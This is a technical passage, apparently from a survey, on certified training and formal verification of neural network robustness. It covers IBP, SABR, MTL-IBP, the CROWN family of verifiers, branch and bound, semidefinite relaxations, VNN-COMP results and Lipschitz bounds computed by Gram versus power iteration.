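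Random weights are far from meeting this condition. A random two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons has a propagation tightness of about 0.056, and the value falls exponentially with depth. IBP training raises tightness, to 0.98 at large radii. Mao and colleagues prove, under fairly strong assumptions about linear networks, that the part of the IBP gradient due to the perturbation increases tightness, and their proofs are computer-checked. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and a standard accuracy of 81.2%, while IBP training gave a tightness of 0.803 and a standard accuracy of 63.0%.

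The restriction also makes it harder to fit the training set. Extra layers normally help a network fit its training data, but when Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the network from half to 16 times the usual width raised the share throughout, with diminishing returns. Adding layers may therefore leave more training examples uncertified.

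### Approaching the target radius slowly

The oldest remedy is to start at ε = 0 and raise the radius gradually. At a tiny radius the intervals are narrow, few ReLUs are unstable and the certified loss is close to the ordinary one. Each increase then starts from weights that already cope with a slightly smaller ball. Some schedules also move gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one, using

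$$\kappa\,L(x,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\mathrm{cert}}(x,y)$$

with κ falling during the ramp-up, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes. The training loss can rise during this phase even when training is going well, because the problem keeps getting harder. A low loss halfway through says nothing about certificates at the final radius.

Lee and colleagues point out that gradually increasing ε during training can backfire with tight relaxations. These relaxations do well at small ε, but their rough loss surface keeps gradient descent from exploring far enough, so the weights stay suited to small perturbations. One fix is to start with CROWN-IBP bounds and shift to IBP bounds as ε grows. This raised certified accuracy from 26.66% to 33.06% at ε = 8/255, but lowered it from 53.78% to 47.74% at ε = 2/255, where tightness matters more.

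Ramp-ups used to be very long. One CIFAR-10 recipe took 900 passes through the data (epochs) to reach the full radius and 2,000 in total. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced much of this to the initial weights. For a layer in which each neuron has n inputs, the expected width of the intervals grows by a factor of

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Delta_i]}{\mathbb E[\Delta_{i-1}]}=\frac n2\,\mathbb E|W|,$$

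where Δᵢ is the interval width in layer i. (The ½ is there because a ReLU halves the width on average.) With the common Xavier initialisation the factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. The bounds explode before training has begun. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n},$$

which makes the factor exactly 1.

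Smaller weights keep the intervals from growing but don't make IBP more accurate. They shrink the true range of outputs along with IBP's box, so the ratio between the two stays the same, as Mao and colleagues note. They also shrink the network's ordinary signal, which can hurt early in training.

IBP training also tends to kill neurons. A ReLU that always outputs zero has an interval of zero width, so switching neurons off is an easy way to tighten the bound, and a network with too many dead neurons cannot classify well. Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each layer's values, and with two penalties during the ramp-up. One penalty keeps the contributions of active and inactive neurons in balance. The other applies when the average interval in some layer grows too wide compared with the input's:

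$$\frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big(0,\ \tau-\frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big),$$

where m is the number of hidden layers and τ, between 0 and 1, sets the tolerance. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target, so the final phase minimises the plain IBP loss.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs of training, certified accuracy was 30.57% without batch normalisation, the new initialisation or the two penalties. Batch normalisation after every layer raised it to 32.99%. Adding only the new initialisation to that network lowered it to 32.37%, but adding the initialisation and both penalties raised it to 34.42%. The networks at 32.99% and 34.42% had the same architecture, relaxation and final loss, and differed only in the path to their final weights. Some of the first network's uncertified examples therefore lacked certificates only because of where training had started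 and how it had proceeded.

### Smoothing the loss with random weight changes

A more direct way to deal with cliffs is to blur them. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ by its average over randomly perturbed weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2I)}\,L(\theta').$$

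The averaged loss is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable, as long as the original loss does not grow too fast. In the CROWN example above, the bound has slope +1 at w = 0.1, which leads gradient descent away from the nearby certificate. Averaging the bound with σ = 0.1 changes the slope at that point to about −1.6, which leads gradient descent towards the certificate. The slope changes sign because some of the perturbed copies of w fall below zero, where the bound is much better.

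The effect of smoothing the loss depends strongly on the amount of smoothing, σ. On a small convolutional network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a misleading local minimum of the CROWN loss in place, σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and σ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of weights θ + ν and θ − ν, and moves in the directions where the two losses differ most. Because it uses only loss values, it can detect abrupt changes in the loss and works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the gradients at a few perturbed weights. Two samples are enough in practice, which makes RGS up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

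With ordinary gradients, the smallest network tested reached 68.47% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 when trained with CROWN, and 82.46% with IBP. PGPE raised the CROWN figure to 85.00%. A complete verifier checked every network, so the difference does not come from verifying with a different relaxation. However, PGPE started from adversarially trained weights, while the other runs started from Shi and colleagues' initialisation, so smoothing may not explain the whole gain. At larger radii, PGPE was not enough to bring CROWN up to IBP's accuracy. With a somewhat bigger network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN reached 22.19% with PGPE and 22.97% with ordinary gradients, while IBP reached 25.72%.

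The RGS experiments are a fairer comparison because they kept the ordinary training settings. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, RGS raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. Even without smoothing, CROWN was well above IBP's 45.36%, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding about small radii.

It is less clear why RGS works. In the example above, the bound's slope is 0 on one side of the cliff and +1 on the other, so their average is never negative and RGS would still lead away from the certificate. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss has jumps, and that discontinuity and sensitivity may not fully explain the paradox. CROWN itself also requires too much computation for the seven-layer networks that the leading methods use.

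### SABR and MTL-IBP

The leading methods keep IBP and its smooth loss but apply it less strictly. SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced, runs IBP on only a small part of the ball. It first chooses a fraction λ and sets τ = λε. A PGD attack finds a bad point x\*, and SABR moves that point just far enough inwards for a box of radius τ around it to fit inside the ball:

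$$x'=\Pi_{B_{\varepsilon-\tau}(x)}(x^*),\qquad L_{\mathrm{SABR}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-\underline m_j(B_\tau(x'))}\Big).$$

Here B_r(x) is the ball of radius r around x, and m̲ⱼ is IBP's lower bound on the correct class's lead over class j, computed only on the small box. At λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Müller and colleagues show that when most of a ReLU layer's inputs are negative, as they are in trained networks, the average width of its output intervals grows more than proportionally with the width of its input intervals. Shrinking the box by a given factor therefore reduces the error by a larger factor.

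One of their CIFAR-10 networks used λ = 0.05 at ε = 2/255, so the box allowed each pixel value to move by at most a tenth of a brightness step either way. Such a box covers less than one part in 10³⁹⁹⁶ of the ball's volume. Covering the whole ball with these boxes is infeasible because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixel values.

MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is simpler. It keeps the whole ball and averages two losses (MTL stands for multi-task learning):

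$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\mathrm{adv}},y)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x,y),$$

where x_adv is the point the attack found. On CIFAR-10 the best values of α were between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 and around 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging the margins inside the loss (CC-IBP) or the logarithms of the two losses (Exp-IBP). With careful tuning, all of these and SABR performed about equally well. They argue that the ability to slide between the attack loss and the certified loss matters more than the exact formula.

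A useful training loss apparently doesn't have to be an accurate estimate of the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues ran a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits the problem into cases, on 100 validation images to get a much more accurate estimate. The best-performing networks had training losses above that estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

### A low training loss without a certificate

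A loss below log 2 certifies an example under pure IBP training, but not under SABR or MTL-IBP. Suppose the lowest margin an attack finds on a two-class example is 3, and IBP's lower bound on the margin is −5. The attack and IBP losses are about 0.05 and 5.01, so at α = 0.01 the MTL-IBP loss is about 0.10. This is far below log 2, yet the true worst-case margin could still be anything from −5 to 3. An MTL-IBP loss below α log 2 (0.007 at α = 0.01) does imply a certificate, because the attack loss is never negative and so the IBP loss must be below log 2.

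SABR has no such threshold, because its bound ignores most of the ball. Take an example at x = 0 with ε = 1, λ = 0.1 and the margin

$$m(x)=1-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.4).$$

A PGD run that starts at any positive x ends at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5. SABR then bounds the margin on [0.8, 1] and correctly gets 0.5, giving a loss of 0.47. But at x = −1 the margin is −0.2, so that input is a counterexample. Further training on the same box could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without removing that counterexample.

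Both cases require running a verifier on each example after training, and a crude verifier is often not enough. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the share of images that IBP could certify dropped quickly, even though IBP had supplied the training bounds. The share that a complete verifier certified rose at first, because the network was less constrained and more accurate, and fell only when λ became very small. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights. On their four-layer network at 2/255, propagation tightness was 0.182 for SABR and 0.803 for IBP, yet a complete verifier certified 57.7% of images for SABR and 51.3% for IBP. Many of SABR's certificates therefore depend on having a strong verifier and time to run it.

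Recent methods mostly build on these two losses. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies SABR's small boxes to variational autoencoders, networks that compress inputs and reconstruct them, and reports gains in both ordinary and certified performance. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds distillation, which also trains the network to imitate a teacher that withstands attacks but is hard to certify. The worst-case mismatch between the two networks is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so the MTL-IBP version again averages a lower bound from an attack and an upper bound from IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a related method, CC-DIST, needs both bounds for its distillation term.

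Tuning is also part of the optimisation problem. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* searched automatically over learning rates, schedules, attack settings and the values of λ and α, and for most methods found settings that beat the published ones on both standard and certified accuracy. Some of the examples that earlier networks left uncertified could therefore be certified by using the same training method with better settings.

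## When a verifier stops before its bound is tight

After training, the weights stay fixed, and whether a robust example gets its certificate depends on the verifier. Many verifiers run an optimisation of their own. For each example, they adjust a set of auxiliary numbers to push up the lower bound on the margin. The bound is valid at every step of this process, so stopping early can lose a certificate but never create a false one. (A few methods lack this property, and their guarantees hold only after convergence.)

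### Why every step gives a valid bound

The reason is weak duality, a basic fact about optimisation with constraints. Suppose the task is to find the smallest value of F(z) among all z with G(z) ≤ 0. Drop the constraint, pick any number λ ≥ 0 and minimise F(z) + λG(z) instead. Then

$$\min_z\,[F(z)+\lambda G(z)]\ \le\ \min_{G(z)\le 0}F(z).$$

Every z that meets the constraint has λG(z) ≤ 0, so the extra term cannot raise the objective there. Dropping the constraint only adds candidates, so it cannot raise the minimum either. Any dual variable (multiplier) λ ≥ 0 therefore gives a valid lower bound, though a bad choice makes the bound loose.

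The toy network from earlier has the margin m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.6 for x between −1 and 1, and IBP's bound for it was −0.4. The first ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least x, so it is also at least αx for any α between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's output is at most (x + 1)/2, the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). Together these give

$$m(x)\ \ge\ \alpha x-\frac{x+1}{2}+0.6=(\alpha-0.5)\,x+0.1,$$

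and the smallest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is 0.1 − |α − 0.5|. Here α is a dual variable that sets how much weight goes on "at least x" and how much on "at least 0".

At α = 0 the bound is −0.4, the same as IBP's. Gradient ascent with steps of 0.1 raises it to −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0 and finally 0.1, so the example is certified only at the fifth step. A run that stops after three steps proves that the margin is at least −0.1. This is true, since the margin is 0.6, but a negative lower bound doesn't certify the example.

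Wong and Kolter built their certified training on this property. Their bound for a whole network has one α for each unstable ReLU, and they prove that every choice of these values between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Once the limits on the hidden neurons are known, computing the bound takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. The weights change thousands of times during training, so solving the inner problem fully each time would be far too slow.

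Wong and Kolter did not optimise α but fixed it at u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits on the ReLU's input. For the toy network that is 0.5, which happens to be the best value. For the margin ReLU(x) + 0.2 on the same interval, the fixed slope gives a lower bound of −0.3, while α = 0 gives the true minimum of 0.2. On networks trained with their loss, fixing the slope loosens the bound only slightly. They solved the underlying linear program exactly for their MNIST classifier and found their bound extremely close to the solution.

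Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, use dual variables in a way that also explains what IBP leaves out. In a simplified version for the toy network, each ReLU gets its own copy of the input, z₁ or z₂, and a multiplier puts a price on any disagreement with x:

$$\min_{x,z_1,z_2\in[-1,1]}\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)+0.6+\mu_1(x-z_1)+\mu_2(x-z_2).$$

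The added terms are zero when the copies are equal, so the minimum is a valid bound for any multipliers, positive or negative. With both multipliers at zero, the copies can differ without penalty and the minimum is −0.4, which is IBP's bound. With μ₂ = −0.5 and μ₁ between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0.1 − |μ₁ − 0.5|, which is the earlier expression with μ₁ in place of α.

That match is expected, because Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, their dual problem is equivalent to the dual of the standard linear program. Their dual problem is also convex, so it has no poor local optima. Because it separates into one small problem per neuron, it works for other activation functions too.

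### Three failures with the same bound

With 0.4 in place of 0.6, the network is still robust everywhere, with a margin of 0.4, but the bound becomes −0.1 − |α − 0.5|. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives −0.1. Optimisation cannot raise the bound further, because the relaxation allows the combination x = 0, first output 0 and second output 0.5, whose margin is −0.1.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 does, because the two-case proof from earlier works here too and gives a margin of 0.4 in either half. (IBP would need more pieces. On [0, 1] it still treats the two outputs as independent, and its bound becomes positive only on pieces shorter than 0.4.)

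A verifier can therefore stop at −0.1 for three different reasons:

| Margin | Work done so far | Bound | What would complete the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.6 | Three steps on α | −0.1 | Two more steps |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.4 | α fully optimised | −0.1 | A split or a tighter relaxation |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.4 | Split at 0, only the left half bounded again | −0.1 | Bounding the right half |

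A verifier can stop before its bound is tight for three reasons: the optimisation is unfinished, the relaxation is loose, or the search is unfinished. The bound alone does not distinguish these causes, and more gradient steps help only with the first. The main verification methods differ in which of the three they can fix.

### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) first sets the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower line by a fixed rule such as CROWN's, then improves all the slopes by gradient steps, clipping each to between 0 and 1. The method, which became known as α-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

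α-CROWN can exceed the exact solution of the linear program, even though its slopes are that program's dual variables. The limits l and u on every hidden neuron are fixed in the linear program, but they also depend on the slopes, so α-CROWN can tighten them. Suppose the toy expression with 0.6 is the input to another ReLU instead of the final margin. With the first slope at 0, that ReLU's lower limit is −0.4, so it is unstable and needs a relaxation. With the slope at 0.5, the lower limit is 0.1, so the ReLU is always on and has no relaxation error.

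Xu and colleagues show this on a real network. The linear program built from the initial limits gave a much tighter bound than unoptimised CROWN. After some gradient steps, α-CROWN's bound was tighter than the linear program's, and a new linear program built from the improved limits gave a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

Optimising the hidden limits makes the problem non-convex, so gradient ascent may settle on suboptimal slopes. The bound is still valid, but nobody can tell from the run whether better slopes exist. Practical versions also compromise by sharing one set of slopes among the neurons of a layer, because optimising a separate set for every hidden neuron's limits would take too many variables.

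### Branch and bound, and what β-CROWN adds

Branch and bound deals with looseness by dividing the problem. It takes an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is below zero. In each of them that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. A fast method such as α-CROWN bounds each subproblem, and the ones that are still negative get split again. The bound for the whole ball is the lowest bound among the subproblems:

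$$\underline m=\min_i\ \underline m_i.$$

The subproblems together cover the ball, so the smallest of their lower bounds is a valid bound for the whole ball whenever the search stops. If a run ends with a thousand subproblems proved and one with a bound of −0.01, the example goes uncertified.

Splitting every ReLU does not guarantee an answer if the bounding method drops the split conditions. The toy network with 0.4 shows why. After splitting both ReLUs there are four cases:

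| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin | Lowest value on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| On | On | x − x + 0.4 | 0.4 |
| On | Off | x + 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Off | On | −x + 0.4 | −0.6 |

The last two cases cannot occur except at x = 0, where the margin is 0.4, because both ReLUs have the same input. CROWN still minimises over the whole interval and gets −0.6 in both cases. No ReLUs are left to split, so the search cannot certify the example even though it is robust. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such bounds alone is incomplete. They use a linear-programming solver to detect impossible cases, but only when the fast method stops making progress or 12,000 unproved subproblems have accumulated.

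Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for that solver. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proved the convergence theorem for IBP training.) They give each split condition its own dual variable β ≥ 0. In the third case the condition is x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx can only lower the margin at inputs that satisfy it:

$$\min_{x\in[-1,1]}\big[(1-\beta)x+0.4\big]=0.4-|1-\beta|.$$

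At β = 0, the bound is −0.6, the same as CROWN's. Gradient ascent increases β, and the bound becomes positive once β passes 0.6 and reaches 0.4 at β = 1. The fourth case works the same way. If a case's conditions contradict each other, as x ≥ 0.1 and x ≤ −0.1 do, raising their multipliers raises the bound without limit, which shows that the case is impossible.

As with α, every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so in the paper's words, "convergence is not necessary to guarantee soundness", though it does determine how tight the bound is. With the best α and β and fixed hidden-layer bounds, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program that includes the split conditions. Combined with branch and bound on ReLUs, β-CROWN is sound and complete.

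β-CROWN's main practical advantage is the number of subproblems it can examine. On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 properties, each ruling out one wrong label for one image, an older verifier that used linear programs examined about 1,000 subproblems in 2,368 seconds on average. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule examined about 510,000 in 226 seconds, roughly 5,000 times as many per second, though much of the gain comes from running on a graphics processor. With the same network and bounding method, a better splitting rule, which tries out a few promising candidates before each split, cut the average to about 208,000 subproblems and 118 seconds. Whether a search finishes in time therefore also depends on which neurons it splits first.

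The *GCP-CROWN* and *BICCOS* extensions in later versions of the α,β-CROWN verifier add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove impossible combinations from the relaxation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of a subproblem that are already proved and tightens the hidden-layer bounds on the rest. On networks that certify the stability of a controller, Clip-and-Verify cut problem size and running time by more than half.

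### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program describes the network exactly and leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable ReLU, with input z in [l, u] and output h, gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a).$$

At a = 0 these conditions force h = 0, and at a = 1 they force h = z. If a can also take any value between 0 and 1, they reduce to the usual linear relaxation. The impossible combination in the toy network, an output of 0.5 at x = 0, corresponds to a = 0.5.

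The solver runs its own branch and bound over the switches, keeping a proven lower bound and the best value found so far at an actual input. If it stops before the two meet, the lower bound is still valid and may already be positive. With exact arithmetic, a robust example can be left uncertified only because the search ran out of time, not because of looseness or unfinished optimisation. However, the search can take exponential time in the worst case, as described earlier, and these solvers typically cannot use graphics processors. On the CIFAR-10 network above, a mixed-integer verifier timed out on 68% of the properties with an hour for each, compared with 3% for β-CROWN with the better splitting rule.

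Mixed-integer programs are still useful for part of the verification. On four small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened some of the bounds on hidden neurons, before starting β-CROWN's search. On one of these networks, with five layers of 100 neurons, the combination certified 69.9% of images, compared with 16.0% for plain CROWN. An attack showed that at most 84.2% could be certified.

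### Semidefinite relaxations

Linear relaxations treat each ReLU separately. A semidefinite relaxation also tracks products of neuron values, which captures some of the dependence between neurons. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU by three conditions:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h(h-z)\le0.$$

The relaxation is loose because it replaces products such as h·z with new variables and requires only that the matrix of these variables be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.

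Off-the-shelf solvers for semidefinite programs of this kind need time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴ for a network with n neurons. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) optimise the dual variables with gradient steps, so memory grows only in proportion to n. Each step takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. The method computes an upper bound on the largest violation, and a bound below zero is the certificate.

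An approximate semidefinite solution is not automatically a valid bound, however. After rescaling every neuron value to lie between −1 and 1, the problem for fixed multipliers is to bound

$$\max_{-1\le x_i\le1}\ c+g^\top x+\tfrac12x^\top Hx.$$

Since 1 − xᵢ² is never negative in this box, adding ½κᵢ(1 − xᵢ²) for any κᵢ ≥ 0 can only raise the value. Let M be the matrix H with an extra row and column for g. If diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue, the maximum is at most c + ½Σκᵢ. The gradient steps usually produce a κ that narrowly misses this condition, so Dathathri and colleagues correct it. With e as the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M, or 0 if that eigenvalue is positive, the bound

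$$c+\tfrac12\sum_i(\kappa_i-e)$$

is valid for every κ ≥ 0, because subtracting e from each entry shifts all the eigenvalues up to zero or above.

For example, the product x₁x₂ is at most 1 when both values lie between −1 and 1. Here c and g are zero, and the extra row is unnecessary. The best choice is κ = (1, 1), which gives exactly 1. If the solver stops at κ = (0.5, 1), the uncorrected formula gives 0.75, which is below the true maximum and so is not a valid bound. The smallest eigenvalue is about −0.28, so the corrected bound is about 1.03, which is valid and only slightly loose.

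The correction gets larger as networks grow, because it applies to every entry. With 10,000 neuron values, a smallest eigenvalue of −0.0002 adds about 1 to the bound, which can easily prevent an example from being certified. Iterative methods usually approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so stopping too soon makes the correction too small. The bound is sound even if the dual variables have not converged, as long as the correction uses a reliable lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue.

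Dathathri and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 1% with linear relaxations to 88% on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since Wang and colleagues certified 35.5% with plain CROWN on what appears to be the same network.

Wang and colleagues compared several verifiers on networks from that study. The table gives the percentage of images certified, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. PRIMA is a verifier that relaxes groups of ReLUs jointly:

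| Network | CROWN | Semidefinite | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |

Each row uses the same weights, so on the MNIST network the choice of verifier alone moves certified accuracy from 1.0% to 70.5%. More running time would not improve the CROWN column, because CROWN has nothing left to optimise. The semidefinite solver took many hours per image and sometimes had trouble converging, so its missing certificates may come from unfinished optimisation as well as a loose relaxation. β-CROWN's advantage comes from splitting, since its bound within each subproblem is still a linear relaxation. On CNN-B, even β-CROWN leaves 18.5% of images with neither a certificate nor a successful attack.

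Tracking products does not always help. For the toy network with 0.4, the semidefinite bound is again −0.1. Its conditions only have to hold on average. They do if the input is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the first ReLU always outputs 0, and the second behaves correctly. The input then averages 0 and the outputs average 0 and 0.5, the same impossible combination as before. Treating the two ReLUs jointly would rule it out, because their outputs are always equal in the actual network.

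### How far splitting goes in practice

VNN-COMP 2026 gives a rough idea of how much these techniques add up to. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN, which combines most of them, and for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if none of them settles the matter. It never splits. The main set of benchmarks had 3,373 instances:

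| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The baseline found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack is apparently enough for most instances that have a counterexample, but most of the proofs require more than bounding the unsplit problem with optimised slopes.

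The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, though. α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on one that cost the same to rent and had twice as many CPU cores but no GPU. If that machine was slower, SuperSimple may have finished fewer gradient steps before the timeout, so some of its failures could be due to unfinished optimisation. The competition also counts SuperSimple as participating in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in all 24.

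The choice of instances matters too. In three benchmarks with 200 instances each, the designers had excluded images that plain CROWN or a similar method could verify, which are the ones a baseline would verify. But almost a third of all instances come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers. The official score weights every benchmark equally and deducts points for wrong answers. On this score, α,β-CROWN got 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and SuperSimple got 665.

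α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved. Its method is complete for ReLU networks, so more time and memory could in principle settle those instances. Some benchmarks contain other functions, such as sigmoids, which remain curved however often the verifier splits them. In those cases a finite search may never close the gap completely if the true margin is close to zero.

One of the competition's benchmarks, ReLUSplitter, makes proofs harder without changing what the network computes. It takes an existing network and turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones. One way to do this uses the identity

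$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-z)+t,$$

which replaces a neuron that is always on with two that switch at t. Every input gets the same scores as before, so the robust examples are exactly the same, but a verifier now has more relaxation error to overcome and more neurons to split.

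## Certificates that need convergence or sampling to be valid

A verifier that optimises a dual bound can stop at any step without producing a false certificate. Other kinds of certificate lack this guarantee because some depend on a number that is correct only once an iteration has converged, and others on a probability that can only be estimated from samples.

### Lipschitz constants from power iteration

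With a Lipschitz constant L for the margin, the certified ℓ2 radius is m(x)/L, so an L that is too small gives a radius that is too large. (If L instead limits how fast the whole vector of scores can move, the radius is m(x)/(√2 L), as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain.)

Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so certifiers bound it layer by layer. A weight matrix W can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value σ₁, and ReLU never increases the distance between two points. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid upper bound L, though often a loose one.

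*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls power iteration the standard way to estimate a layer's norm. It starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, and takes ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ as the estimate. No vector is stretched by more than the norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Take W = diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, and start at (1, 1)/√2. With a margin of 1 the correct radius is 0.5, but power iteration gives a larger one at every step. The last two columns show an alternative, Gram iteration:

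| Steps | Power iteration | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.51 | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 0.501 | 2.001 | 0.4998 |

The first radius is a false certificate if the margin is this layer's first output, 2x₁. At x = (0.5, 0) the margin is 1, but a radius of 0.63 includes the point (−0.1, 0), where the margin is −0.2. Starting at (0, 1) would be worse, because the estimate would stay at 1 forever. A random start almost never lies exactly in that direction, but one close to it takes longer to converge.

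Errors also compound across layers. If the estimates for eight layers are each 1% too low, their product is almost 8% too low. The certificate is then unproven, though it may still be true because the product of the exact norms usually overestimates L.

Gram iteration comes from Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. It works on the matrix itself:

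$$G_1=W,\qquad G_{t+1}=G_t^\top G_t,\qquad \sigma_1\ \le\ \|G_t\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{\,2^t}\Big)^{1/2^t}.$$

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the sum. The result is an upper bound on the largest singular value at every step, and stopping early only makes the radius smaller than it could be.

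In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more work, though, because it multiplies a matrix by a matrix rather than by a vector.

The bound must also apply to the matrix the network actually uses. For convolutional layers, Delattre and colleagues assume circular padding, in which the image wraps around at its edges, but most networks pad with zeros. The norm can be larger with zero padding, so a bound computed for circular padding can be too low. For example, a one-dimensional filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour has, on three pixels, a norm of about 1.73 with circular padding and 1.80 with zero padding.

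The machine-checked certifier whose rounding problems Murray studied uses Gram iteration. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, by its developers Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), compares it with an older certifier based on power iteration. In these comparisons, using a sound bound reduced coverage very little. On the same MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the new certifier certified only 0.02 percentage points fewer test images than the older one. For CIFAR-10, the shares of images both certified and correctly classified differed by 0.22 points. Computing the bound took about 20 minutes for the Fashion MNIST network and hours for the CIFAR-10 one, but this is done only once per network. Certifying an output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds.

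The worst failure in that study came from an error in how the old certifier rescaled vectors between steps, which running more iterations would not have fixed. The error mattered for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved one layer's weights and doubled the next layer's, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as correct and robust at ε = 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of them.

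### Layers built to have norm 1

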